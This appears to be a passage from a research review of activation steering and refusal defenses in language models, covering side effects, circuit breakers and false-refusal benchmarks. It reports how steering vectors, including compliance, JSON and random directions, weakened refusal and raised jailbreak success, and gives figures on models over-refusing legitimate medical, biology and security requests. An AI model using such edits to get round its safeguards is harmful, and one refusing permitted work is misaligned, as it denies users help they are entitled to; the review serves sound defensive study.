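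An always-on edit should damage long written answers more than multiple-choice answers because it acts on every token. A multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, while a written answer takes hundreds of tokens. Suppose an edit gives each token a 0.2 percent chance of starting an error from which the model can't recover. A one-token answer would avoid such an error 99.8 percent of the time, but a 300-token answer would do so only 55 percent of the time. The Llama results fit this pattern. At a clamp value of 3.0, the model still scored 53 percent on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, but only 7 percent on GSM8K, which requires written working.

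That rule isn't reliable, however. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), MMLU was the most sensitive of three benchmarks. One method for making Llama-3.3-70B more honest lowered its MMLU score by 16 points, because the method classified ordinary text as not honest enough and corrected it. This also shows that large models can be damaged. Results on one type of test can't replace results on the other, and many of the reassuring figures for steering come only from multiple-choice tests.

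### Changes in other behavior

Benchmarks of ability don't measure how a model behaves toward people. Siu and colleagues looked for changes in this behavior using five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They steered each model toward one goal at a time, such as fewer hallucinations, less bias or more compliance with harmful requests, and then used 17 datasets covering seven areas to measure what else changed. They excluded settings that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much, so most of their results describe edits that had already passed a check for side effects.

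Social behavior suffered most, with losses of up to 76 percent. This category covers flattery, favoring certain brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations unnecessarily. Steering models to comply with harmful requests consistently made them flatter users more and try more to prolong conversations. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political leanings to the left and Llama's to the right.

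Siu and colleagues found that reasoning hardly changed, with an average shift below 2 percent. This seems to conflict with the collapse in reasoning that O'Brien and colleagues saw, but both reasoning datasets are multiple-choice, so they could have missed damage to written reasoning. Siu and colleagues also steered toward compliance, while a defense steers toward refusal, which may have different side effects.

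Later work has supported the general finding. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviors affects the others in three open models. Side effects were widespread and often asymmetric. For example, strengthening one behavior could amplify a second, while strengthening the second suppressed the first. The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23 percent of the effects, so they are hard to predict from that similarity alone. However, the researchers found a way to predict many of them before steering, so a developer could at least know which behaviors to check.

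Steering a model's hidden states sometimes makes it less safe. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that ordinary steering vectors made models easier to jailbreak, although scores on MMLU and a trivia test typically changed by less than 5 percent. Those small changes are the best evidence that steering can leave knowledge mostly intact.

### Steering compared with prompting

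Any method of changing a model's behavior may have side effects, so editing hidden states should be compared with other ways of getting the same change. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including steering with autoencoder features, fine-tuning and plain prompting, on two sizes of Gemma 2. They used each method to make answers express a given concept, such as a topic or style, with up to 500 concepts in total. They measured side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks.

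On both models, every steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than a well-written prompt also did more damage than the prompt. Stronger steering generally caused more side effects, as it did in Phi-3 Mini and Llama. Methods that learned their edit through training tended to balance concept expression and damage better than those that computed a direction from averages, which suggests that some of the damage is avoidable.

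Yang and colleagues didn't test refusal, and prompting is a weaker alternative there because an attacker can write text to counteract the prompt. With a system prompt, Phi-3 Mini failed to refuse a third of unsafe WildGuard prompts. Still, their results make it hard to dismiss the losses in Phi-3 Mini as peculiar to one model and one feature.

### Editing only the requests that need it

O'Brien and colleagues also tried steering only when a separate language model classified the prompt as unsafe. Phi-3 Mini then refused 85.9 percent of unsafe WildGuard prompts and 9.1 percent of safe ones, and scored 66.2 on MMLU and 84.7 on GSM8K. Nearly all the damage disappeared, which is consistent with the case for selective steering. However, the test was easy for the classifier, whose makers also created WildGuard, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that attackers could fool it.

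Ding and colleagues also restored benchmark scores under REINS by adding a gate based on the prompt's autoencoder features. MT-Bench returned to 7.22, MMLU-Pro to 49.9 and GPQA to 40.0, while harmful answers stayed at 26.7 percent. Gating doesn't always prevent side effects, though. When Siu and colleagues conditionally steered Llama-3.1-8B to stop it from contradicting its source text, the model still became partly jailbroken, much more biased and less moral.

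Even when a gate works, simply refusing the prompts that trigger it might be better than steering. The REINS gate triggered on 99.3 percent of the harmful test prompts, so refusing whenever it triggered would have blocked nearly all of them. The steered model still gave harmful answers to more than a quarter. The advantage of steering is that a false alarm does not always lead to a refusal. The gate triggered on 13 of the 300 safe prompts that resembled harmful ones, but refusals among those 300 rose only from 11 to 14.

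## Whether refusal can be separated from other behavior

The damage that O'Brien and colleagues found in Phi-3 Mini could be an engineering fault or a consequence of how the model represents refusal. If refusal has its own part of hidden-state space, a careful enough edit could increase refusals without affecting other behavior. But if the two overlap, any edit strong enough to stop a determined attacker will also do some damage to the other behavior.

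### How overlap turns into damage

As in the earlier toy model, adding a dose α of a direction d shifts the reading along another direction w by α(d·w). If d and w have length 1, d·w is the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose the dose is 10 and some ability depends on the reading along w, which is normally 2.

| Cosine between d and w | Reading after the edit |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 |
| 0.016 | 2.16 |
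| 0 | 2 |
| −0.3 | −1 |

When hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, because the root mean square cosine is 1/√4,096, or 1/64. Chance overlap of that size barely affects any one ability at this dose, while a cosine of −0.3 reverses the sign of the reading.

A model's hidden states probably represent far more features than they have dimensions, but refusal doesn't necessarily overlap with other features. In a hidden state with 4,096 dimensions, refusal could have one dimension to itself while all the other features share the remaining 4,095. Only measurement can show whether training produces this arrangement.

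The formula is symmetric, since d·w = w·d. If steering toward refusal shifts the reading of another trait, then steering toward that trait at the same dose shifts the refusal reading by the same amount. This matters because most of the evidence comes from experiments that steered toward other traits and observed the effect on refusal.

### Why perpendicular directions can still interact

The formula holds only at the layer where the edit happens. Later layers contain nonlinear steps that can mix directions that were separate. Let d = (1, 0) stand for refusal and w = (0, 1) for arithmetic, and let the hidden state be (0, 1). Suppose the next layer subtracts ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 2) from the second coordinate.

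- Without steering, the layer computes ReLU(−1) = 0, and the arithmetic reading stays at 1.
- At a dose of 1, it computes ReLU(0) = 0, and the reading is still 1.
- At a dose of 4, it computes ReLU(3) = 3, and the reading drops to −2.

The cosine stays at zero, but arithmetic fails once the strength of the intervention passes a threshold. A similar mechanism could explain why Llama's GSM8K score collapsed suddenly when O'Brien and colleagues raised the clamp value from 2.5 to 3.0.

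Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, shows that directions in real language models do not always simply stand for concepts. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model toward four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer toward their own task but whose sum steers toward an unrelated third task. If directions simply stood for concepts, adding a vector at greater strength would produce more of the same behavior, and adding two vectors together would produce both behaviors.

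One can object that Hewitt searched for such vectors with an optimizer, and that a refusal direction computed from averages may behave much better. Hewitt replies that averages of hidden states are odd objects too, and asks anyone who relies on this distinction to define what makes a vector natural. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may really be linear. The experiments therefore don't show that refusal is entangled with anything, only that an edit can do harm even when the cosine is small, and that passing a test at one dose is weak evidence about the next dose.

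### Steering toward other goals changes refusal

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* provides the most systematic evidence of overlap. The paper computes each model's refusal direction with the method of Arditi and colleagues, then measures the cosine similarity between that direction and steering vectors for traits such as self-awareness, flattery and openness. It compares this similarity with each vector's effect on a simple jailbreak. The jailbreak became more successful with vectors that pointed away from refusal and less successful with vectors that pointed toward it. Cosine similarity explained between 85 and 91 percent of the variation in this effect in five models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, but only 2 percent in a model of 3 billion parameters.

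Those percentages are a little weaker evidence than they look, because the reported p-values imply only about nine vectors per model. But steering had large effects, ranging from a 50-percentage-point drop in attack success to a 57-point rise. A trait's meaning was a poor predictor of its effect. For example, steering models toward coordinating with other AI systems made them harder to jailbreak.

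The same pattern held on harmless prompts. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, which pointed toward refusal, sharply increased false refusals in the Qwen models, while a vector for self-awareness, which pointed away from refusal, reduced them.

To test whether the overlap caused these effects, the researchers subtracted the part along the refusal direction from each steering vector and steered again. In the larger models, the effect on attack success shrank by only 15 to 25 percent, which is surprisingly little given how well the cosine had predicted the effect. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* offers two explanations. Refusal may depend on several directions, so a vector cleared of one would still overlap with the others. Later layers may also rebuild the missing component, as in the toy example. If the only problem is that refusal has several directions, a wider search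 might find the rest.

Developers could weaken refusal this way by accident. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered three open models toward two goals a company might well have: complying with requests more readily, and answering in JSON, a format for structured data. Both edits worked. JSON steering, for example, raised Llama 2 7B's share of valid JSON answers from 61 to 74 percent. The researchers then gave the models 400 harmful requests from HarmBench without any jailbreak. Compliance steering raised the share that Llama 3 8B carried out from 2 to 38.5 percent, and JSON steering raised Llama 2's share from 0 to 11.5 percent. An automated jailbreak that succeeded 77 percent of the time on the unsteered Llama 2 succeeded 95 percent of the time with compliance steering and 89 percent with JSON steering.

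Xiong and colleagues explain this with the same arithmetic. If a model refuses when some harmfulness score exceeds a threshold, steering can push a harmful request's score below it.

The compliance result is weak evidence on whether refusal overlaps with other behavior, because the compliance vector is just a refusal vector with its sign reversed. The JSON result is more informative, since a data format has no obvious connection with harm, but shared hidden-state space isn't the only possible explanation. Steering changed the models' word choice most in the first few tokens, where a refusal normally starts. JSON opens with a bracket and a refusal with words like "I'm sorry", so the two may conflict at the opening words even if the model represents them separately. JSON steering also reportedly moved 58 percent of harmful prompts to the harmless side of a boundary, but the researchers drew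 that boundary on a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional map that distorts distances, so the figure is only suggestive.

### Random directions

Directions chosen at random also weaken refusal, so overlap with refusal can't fully explain the effect. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added random vectors to the hidden states of several open models and counted how often the models complied with harmful requests. In the ICLR 2026 version of the paper, compliance rose from 0 percent to between 1 and 13 percent. Harmless features from a sparse autoencoder had a comparable effect. A forum post about the work, *Rogue Scalpel*, gives "brand identity" and "Portugal" as examples of these features and adds that correlation with the refusal direction doesn't simply explain the results.

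A random direction has almost no overlap with the refusal direction, so the size of the edit seems a likelier cause of weakened refusal. Korznikov and colleagues added vectors between three quarters and twice as long as the average hidden state. At the upper end, a perpendicular vector stretches the hidden state by a factor of √5, or about 2.24. The usual rescaling then shrinks every component of the original hidden state to about 45 percent of its size, including any that trigger refusal.

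These results are therefore better evidence that large disturbances break refusal than that the model's representations of refusal and Portugal overlap. They may also help explain why amplifying a philosophy feature did so much damage to Phi-3 Mini. A defense that needs a large edit would still cause this damage wherever refusal is located, but one that worked with a smaller edit would not.

### Edits that pass the ordinary tests

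Goyal and Daumé III (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, argue that researchers have been checking too narrowly for side effects. They distinguish three kinds of specificity, meaning the extent to which an edit changes only its target:

- General specificity is whether the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities.
- Control specificity is whether it keeps behavior closely related to the target.
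- Robust specificity is whether it keeps that related behavior when conditions change, for example under attack.

Their main case is steering a model to give fewer false refusals. They tested whether the steered model still refuses harmful requests, including when a jailbreak is placed in front of the request. They tested five steering methods on four models, using versions designed to preserve proper refusals. The table gives the percentage of safe responses to harmful requests before steering, and the change in percentage points afterward.

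| Model | Plain requests: before | Plain requests: change, five methods | Jailbreaks: before | Jailbreaks: change, five methods | Jailbreaks: change, perpendicular method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97 | −10 to +1 | 55 | −30 to −19 | −25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88 | −3 to +5 | 60 | −18 to −5 | −12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95 | −8 to +1 | 92 | −15 to −8 | −9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 92 | +4 | 60 | −16 to −10 | −10 |

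The method in the last column, which is the most relevant to the dispute, computes one direction for false refusal, from harmless requests that sound harmful, and another for true refusal, from harmful requests. It makes the false-refusal direction perpendicular to the true-refusal direction, then removes the false-refusal direction from the hidden states. Despite this separation, safety fell by 9 to 25 points under jailbreaks, though it stayed within 3 points of its original level on plain harmful requests for every model.

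Goyal and Daumé III looked at the hidden states to find out why. Harmful requests with a jailbreak in front had hidden states close to those of harmless requests, so an edit that made the model more willing to answer harmless requests also affected the jailbroken ones. Making the edit perpendicular to the true-refusal direction offered little protection, because that direction came from plain harmful requests and the jailbreak had moved the hidden states away from those. They also studied steering against unfaithful answers and again found that the related behavior they wanted to preserve didn't hold when conditions changed.

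Yet the study also contains some of the better evidence that refusal can be separated from other behavior. MMLU and GSM8K scores mostly stayed the same, and only one of the 20 combinations of method and model lost significantly on general measures, with MMLU falling from 62 to 33 percent. At these edit strengths, refusal seems to overlap much more with neighboring safety behavior than with knowledge or arithmetic. But these edits *reduce* refusals, while a defense has to increase them, and the damage in Phi-3 Mini came from increasing refusals.

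### Cleaning a steering vector

Li and Kasneci, who had helped document the overlap between steering vectors and refusal, later found a way to remove most of the overlap's effect. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (2026), they also subtract a single direction from each steering vector, but they learn that direction instead of using the standard refusal direction. Their method, CAST, is unrelated to the conditional steering of Lee and colleagues.

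For a steering vector v and a learned direction r of length 1, the cleaned vector is v − (r·v)r, scaled back up to the original length. The training looks for the r that minimizes

L_safety + λ₁(L_effect − ε₁) + λ₂(L_refusal − ε₂)

L_safety measures how much steering lowers the probability of words such as "cannot" at the start of answers to harmful requests. L_effect measures how far the cleaned vector's answers drift from the original vector's on the behavior the developer wants. L_refusal measures how much more likely refusal words become on harmless requests. ε₁ and ε₂ are the limits on drift and extra refusal. Whenever the model exceeds a limit, the matching weight λ grows, which increases that limit's influence on training.

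The researchers steered three models toward accepting correction, seeking power and self-awareness. This is the average attack success rate over those behaviors and seven attack settings, in percent:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original steering vector | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Standard refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
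| Learned direction removed | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

Removing one learned direction undid nearly all the harm that steering did to safety, and on both Qwen models attacks succeeded less often than without any steering. The intended effect of steering averaged 88 to 113 percent of its original strength. False refusals on XSTest stayed within about 3 points of the unsteered model's. The results held for three attacks that the researchers hadn't used in training, which suggests that they don't depend on particular prompts.

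This is the strongest evidence that overlap can be an engineering fault, but the separation has limits. The learned directions differed between behaviors, with cosines between 0.24 and 0.84. Averaging the three directions for Qwen2.5-7B and removing the average from a new vector for flattery eliminated only about half the added risk. Each vector also needs its own training, which takes about 90 minutes on one data-center processor for the smaller models. Some risk can remain at high doses. With Llama steered toward accepting correction at the highest dose, one attack still gained 12.5 points over the unsteered model, compared with 47.2 points with the original vector.

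Li and Kasneci describe the harmful component as separable but "tightly entangled" with useful behavior, based on a version of their method without the two limits. On Llama, removing the limits cut attack success by only another 2 points, and false refusals were 50 points higher than in the unsteered model. But an objective that only rewards refusal does nothing to keep the model from refusing nearly everything, and the version with limits shows that a better solution existed.

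The GSM8K results are more relevant to whether a defense weakens a model's other abilities. The original vectors lowered Llama's score by 3 to 7 points from 81.9, and the cleaned vectors lowered it by 4 to 7. Removing the component that weakened safety didn't improve arithmetic, so that component wasn't the cause of the lower scores. The method shows that a model can be steered toward some other goal without weakening refusal, but whether it can be steered toward refusal without losing other abilities remains open.

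*OPIUM*, another method from 2026, comes closer to addressing that question because it also cleans refusal vectors. It looks for a new vector that keeps the intended effect while matching safer behavior on prompts where the original vector fails. For refusal vectors, however, it targets false refusals rather than wrong answers.

### Sparse refusal vectors

Another argument for separability is that refusal steering seems to use only a small part of the model. Cheng and colleagues ran three models with and without a refusal vector and estimated how much of the difference passed through each connection between the models' components. Between 8 and 11 percent of the connections from the steering layer onward were enough to recover 85 percent of the effect. In a check on one model, random sets of connections, each set twice that size, recovered less than 10 percent.

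The vectors could also be much sparser. When the researchers set the least influential numbers in each vector to zero, the vectors kept most of their control over refusal with 85 percent of the numbers set to zero on Gemma 2 2B, 88 percent on Qwen 3 8B and 96 percent on Llama 3.2 3B. One Llama vector with only 9 of its 3,072 numbers left lost about 5 percent of its effect on one benchmark.

A few connections are enough for refusal, but other behaviors may also depend on them, so editing them may not be safe. The main experiments of Cheng and colleagues don't test this, because they measure refusal and compliance, not arithmetic or knowledge. Deleting 40 percent of a vector's numbers at random did little harm, so the refusal signal is apparently redundant and spread over many numbers, even if a few can carry it.

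A sparse steering vector should do somewhat less damage to other behavior, but mainly because it is shorter. The typical shift along an unrelated random direction depends on the vector's length, not on how many of its entries are zero. Setting entries to zero shortens the vector, and if this removes half the squared length, the typical shift falls by about 29 percent.

Vectors that look quite different at the steering layer can still work through mostly the same connections, which counts against judging separation by cosines. Cheng and colleagues compared refusal vectors from three different methods on two of the models. The vectors had cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42 with each other, but the connections they used overlapped by about 90 percent or more. Some overlap was to be expected because all three vectors had the same purpose.

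The definition of refusal is also unsettled. *LLM-VA* (2026) reports that models represent the decision to answer and the judgment of whether a request is safe as nearly perpendicular directions. A defender might therefore be able to change the decision without changing the safety judgment, but doing so could still harm arithmetic. The paper treats the separation as a defect because a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Its method links the two directions by changing the weights, and it kept about 96 percent of utility across 12 models.

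### An experiment that could decide

The most direct test would reverse the method of Li and Kasneci. Researchers would start with a vector that steers toward refusal and train a cleaned version. The training would hold refusals of jailbroken harmful requests at a fixed level, say 95 percent, while changing the answers to a broad set of harmless tasks as little as possible. They would then apply the cleaned vector to every request and test the model on tasks not used in training, including long written answers, mathematics and other languages. They would count wrong answers separately from refusals. Unlike null-space projection, which computes a different edit for each hidden state, this design uses one fixed vector, so it couldn't succeed by leaving harmless requests alone.

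The cleaned vector needs to be compared with the original refusal vector, scaled to give the same refusal rate, and with random vectors of the same length as the cleaned one. The comparison with random vectors would show how much damage comes from the size of the edit alone.

If the cleaned vector kept the model's accuracy on the new tasks, the earlier losses would be due to an engineering fault, at least for that model. If it did about as much damage as the random vectors, the size of the edit would be the problem, and researchers would need to find smaller edits that still stop attacks. If it did clearly more damage than the random vectors, refusal would probably share space with the abilities that suffered. A poor search for directions to remove could produce the same result, though, so to show that the loss is unavoidable, researchers would also need to find that it persists when they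 remove more directions, train on more tasks and move to larger models.

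## How many harmless requests are refused

Circuit breakers leave ordinary test scores almost unchanged, but estimates of how often they make a model refuse harmless requests vary widely. Zou and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers refused 6.2 percent of harmless WildChat requests. Another team later retrained the same model in a similar way and found that it refused 52 percent of a different set of harmless prompts. The retraining explains part of the gap, but much of it comes from the choice of prompts. Few WildChat requests touch on a dangerous topic, while every prompt in the other set could be mistaken for a dangerous one.

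### Circuit breakers retrained for long conversations

In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop multi-turn jailbreaks, which approach a forbidden topic over several messages. They trained new circuit-breaker models instead of testing the one Zou and colleagues had released, and added to the training data harmful answers that multi-turn attacks had drawn from another chatbot. They also trained a version without those answers, which is closer to the original training method, and two versions with changes of their own.

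The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B, in percent. The first three rows give attack success rates and the next four give false refusal rates. OKTest and PHTest, like XSTest and OR-Bench, consist of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

| | No defense | Circuit breakers, original data | With multi-turn data | With borderline harmless prompts too | Full X-Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
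| ActorAttack | 58.5 | 36.5 | 16.5 | 15.0 | 16.5 |
| RedQueen | 25.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Crescendo | 34.0 | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| XSTest | 6.8 | 12.0 | 23.6 | 14.0 | 8.4 |
| OKTest | 9.0 | 16.0 | 27.7 | 18.0 | 14.0 |
| OR-Bench | 8.0 | 14.3 | 36.0 | 11.7 | 8.0 |
| PHTest | 13.7 | 26.0 | 52.0 | 35.3 | 28.7 |
| MMLU | 68.3 | 68.1 | 67.7 | 68.1 | 67.9 |

Compared with the original data, the multi-turn data more than halved the success rate of ActorAttack but roughly doubled false refusals. MMLU scores hardly changed. The contrast was greater on Qwen2.5-14B, where circuit breakers with multi-turn data raised false refusals on PHTest from 4 to 64.3 percent while MMLU fell by 0.4 points.

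Lu, Liu and colleagues proposed a rival method, so they had less reason to tune circuit breakers well. But An, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had no rival defense to promote, and they also found, in *Automatic Pseudo-Harmful Prompt Generation for Evaluating False Refusals in Large Language Models*, that circuit breakers considerably raised false refusals on PHTest, a test they built. Even the version trained on the original data refused at least 75 percent more prompts than the undefended model on all four tests.

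Defenses that don't act on hidden states also refuse harmless requests. When Lu, Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3 to refuse harmful requests in long conversations, it refused 27.2 percent of safe XSTest prompts and 57.3 percent of PHTest prompts, and ActorAttack still succeeded 19.5 percent of the time. By these measures, circuit breakers were no worse than ordinary refusal training.

### Separating borderline requests from harmful ones

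Lu, Liu and colleagues give "What are the harmful effects of meth on the human body?" as an example of a harmless request. A helpful answer shares its subject and much of its vocabulary with an answer about making the drug. They argue that the two kinds of answer also have similar hidden states, so training that diverts the harmful answers also diverts the harmless ones. Their t-SNE map of Llama-3's hidden states after circuit-breaker training shows some harmless answers among the harmful ones, but the refusal rates are better evidence.

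The usual retain set does little to prevent this if most of its conversations are far from any sensitive topic. X-Boundary therefore adds up to 500 borderline harmless prompts, with helpful answers written by GPT-4o. It also adds a separation loss:

ReLU(cos(new refusal, original harmless))

Here "new refusal" is the hidden state that the model being trained computes for a refusal of a harmful request, and "original harmless" is the frozen model's hidden state for a helpful answer to a borderline request. The loss uses refusals because the researchers expect training to turn most harmful states into refusal states anyway.

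Like the rerouting loss, it reaches zero once the two states are perpendicular. The retain loss keeps the harmless state near its original value.

On Llama-3, ActorAttack succeeded 16.5 percent of the time against the full method, the same rate as against circuit breakers, while false refusals on OR-Bench fell back to the undefended model's 8 percent. The OR-Bench result somewhat overstates the improvement, because the borderline training prompts came from the same collection. The researchers removed overlaps with the test, but prompts produced by the same process still resemble each other. On PHTest, a fairer check, the defended model still refused twice as many prompts as the undefended model.

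The separation loss helped most on tests unlike the training prompts. Adding borderline prompts had already cut false refusals on OR-Bench by two thirds, and the loss reduced them little further, but on XSTest it cut them from 14.0 to 8.4 percent. Adding borderline prompts also made Mistral more vulnerable to the RedQueen attack, whose success rate rose from 11.5 to 30 percent without the loss but only to 13.5 percent with it.

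Most of the extra refusals were therefore unnecessary for this level of protection, at least against these attacks. The multi-turn training data came from ActorAttack itself, so the results are weaker evidence about attacks the defender hasn't seen.

### How the tests choose their prompts

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten safe prompts, 25 for each of ten ways a safe question can resemble an unsafe one. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), and others ask about violence in a video game or the private details of a fictional character. The overall refusal rate depends strongly on the mix of types. GPT-4, for example, refused 52 percent of the questions about fictional characters' private details and almost none of the others.

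*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) generated its test prompts automatically. A language model wrote harmful prompts and then rewrote each as five prompts meant to be harmless but likely to be refused. Three other models checked the rewrites, and the researchers kept the 80,000 that a majority labeled safe. A harder subset of about 1,000 contains only prompts that at least three leading models refused.

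An and colleagues built PHTest by using the internals of three open models, including Llama-3-8B, to search for fluent prompts that the models were likely to refuse. They then removed harmful prompts by hand and labeled the rest as harmless (2,069) or controversial (1,191). A controversial prompt might have an innocent purpose or a malicious one, so refusing it can be a policy choice rather than an error.

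Newer tests use models' refusals to build their prompts. *EVOREFUSE* (2025) uses a language model to add sensitive words to harmless instructions until other models refuse them, and *DDOR* (2026) combines fragments that have already triggered refusals.

Selecting prompts this way makes the tests sensitive, but their scores don't show how often a model refuses harmless requests in everyday use. A model retested on every harmless request it had ever refused would refuse most of them again, even if it had originally refused only one request in a million. Cui and colleagues built their own prompts because, they say, random samples of natural prompts yield very few refusals.

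Selection also concentrates labeling mistakes. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8 percent of the prompts that passed their judges could be harmful. That would be about 1,400 of the 80,000, more than the whole hard subset. Models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts, so unless later checks removed them, a fair number may have ended up in the hard subset, with their refusals wrongly counted as false refusals.

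*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how much current models' refusal rates depend on the choice of test. The study tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on several collections of requests. It counted refusals written by the model separately from requests blocked by the company's own filter. Blocked requests were common only for Claude Opus 5. All figures are percentages.

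| Test | Refusals written by the model, lowest to highest of six | Blocked by a filter, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.4–2.8 | 1.2 |
| OKTest | 0.3–1.7 | 0.0 |
| PHTest, harmless | 1.5–5.7 | 3.3 |
| PHTest, controversial | 3.0–20.1 | 12.4 |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 6.2–32.8 | 17.4 |
| FalseReject | 15.2–45.2 | 13.0 |

XSTest and OKTest are now so easy that they no longer separate these models, though they can still reveal damage from a new defense. On the hard OR-Bench prompts, Opus 5 itself refused only 6.2 percent, but its filter blocked another 17.4 percent. Counting only the model's own refusals would miss nearly three quarters of the total. The same mistake is easy to make with a gate on hidden states, because the gate can stop a request before the model writes anything.

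Searching for stock phrases can overcount or undercount refusals. Across all the prompts in that study, including harmful ones, this method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8 percent, compared with 20.9 percent from judges who read the answers. For Opus 5, it gave 7.0 percent, compared with 11.5 percent from the judges.

### Medicine, biology and security

Tests on ordinary traffic, by contrast, can miss false refusals. An and colleagues point out that defense designers often check usability on WildChat or on mathematics and coding problems, which rarely provoke false refusals. If one request in 500 comes from someone defending a computer network, a sample of 500 will contain one such request on average, and will probably show no refusals even if the defense refuses 12 percent of such requests.

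A 12 percent refusal rate is realistic. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), three models refused 12.2 percent of 2,390 requests from an authorized competition in which participants defend networks. They refused 30.5 percent of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", but 11.2 percent of comparable requests without them. Defenders can hardly avoid such words because they have to describe the attacks they are trying to stop.

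In medicine, the highest refusal rates come from Claude Fable 5. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested it before Anthropic's August update narrowed its biology safeguards. The model refused 17.4 percent of the questions in MedQA, which resemble those in US medical licensing exams, and 20 percent of those in PubMedQA, which are about research abstracts. On RareBench, where the task is to suggest diagnoses from a patient's symptoms, it refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4 percent of the questions on any of these tests.

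Fable 5 failed to give the right answer to 258 MedQA questions, mostly because it refused. The other three models all got 215 of those right, so difficulty doesn't explain the refusals. Fable 5 scored 79.7 percent when refusals were counted as wrong answers and 96.6 percent on the questions it answered. More than nine in ten of the refused questions came from the basic science part of the exam, so a medical student would notice the safeguard much more than the average user would.

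*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on protein design, which is used to develop drugs. Each of its 47 sets of three prompts described the same kind of task for an ordinary human protein, for a protein from a dangerous microbe, and for a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated microbe. Six models refused between 32 and 92 percent of the requests about human proteins, and the other 13 refused 6 percent or less.

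These studies measure whole products, in which a refusal can come from the model's training, a probe or a text classifier, so they can't show how many of the refusals are caused by a defense on hidden states.

### One million requests

Suppose a chatbot receives one million requests, of which 100 are harmful. The other 999,900 are harmless.

- If a defense adds four percentage points of false refusals, it stops about 40,000 harmless requests.
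- If it refuses 0.05 percent of harmless requests, it stops about 500.

Zou and colleagues measured a four-point rise in refusals on WildChat for Llama-3, while Anthropic's cascade with a probe flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic. The systems cover different harms, so these figures don't show which is better. The four-point figure is also imprecise, because with only 500 requests in the sample, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 1.5 to 6.5 points.

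Even if each defense caught all 100 harmful requests, the first would refuse 400 harmless requests for every harmful one, and the second would refuse five. If they caught only half the harmful requests, both ratios would double. Whether 400 is too many depends on how serious the harm is. A company might accept that ratio to keep someone from building a biological weapon, but probably not to prevent rude poems.

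The rates from borderline tests can't go straight into this calculation. Circuit breakers with multi-turn data added 28 points of false refusals on OR-Bench, which would mean 280,000 refusals per million if every request resembled an OR-Bench prompt. If one in a thousand does, these requests add only 280. The everyday total is

extra refusals = N × (s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + …)

where N is the number of requests, each s is the share of traffic that one kind of request makes up, and each f is the rise in false refusals for that kind. Borderline tests estimate a few of the f values, but they say nothing about s. WildChat reflects a real mix of requests but gives only the sum, and 500 requests are too few to break it down by subject.

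*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes five criteria for deciding whether to refuse a security request, including how often legitimate users are likely to make it.

### How refusing too much lowers attack success

Röttger and colleagues note that a model that refuses everything is harmless but useless. Refusing too many requests can also make a poor defense look good. If attacks succeed 60 percent of the time and a defense refuses half of all requests at random, the attack success rate falls to 30 percent, even though the defense can't distinguish attacks from harmless requests.

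Tests that use fixed multi-turn attacks exaggerate how much a defense's refusals protect the model. Suppose an attack succeeds 60 percent of the time without the defense, and works only if the model answers five messages in a row. If the defense refuses each message with a probability of 20 percent, the chance that all five get through is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so attack success falls to about 20 percent. A real attacker could rephrase a refused message and carry on, which a fixed script can't do.

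Lu, Liu and colleagues found a similar result with a different defense, gradient ascent, which trains a model to make harmful answers less likely. On Qwen2.5-7B, it cut the Crescendo attack's success rate from 62 to 12 percent, and the model's MMLU score rose slightly. But the model refused 58 percent of safe XSTest prompts and 85 percent of PHTest prompts. Someone who saw only the attack results and MMLU would have thought the defense had almost no downside. The researchers conclude that attack success rates are unreliable when false refusal rates are very high.

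A low false refusal rate can also be misleading, because the defense may simply be weak. On a version of Llama-8B trained to reason at length, circuit breakers raised false refusals on OR-Bench only from 1.0 to 3.7 percent, but they lowered ActorAttack's success rate only from 83.5 to 77.5 percent.

Weidener and colleagues combine the two sides in a single number, Youden's J:

J = share of harmful requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

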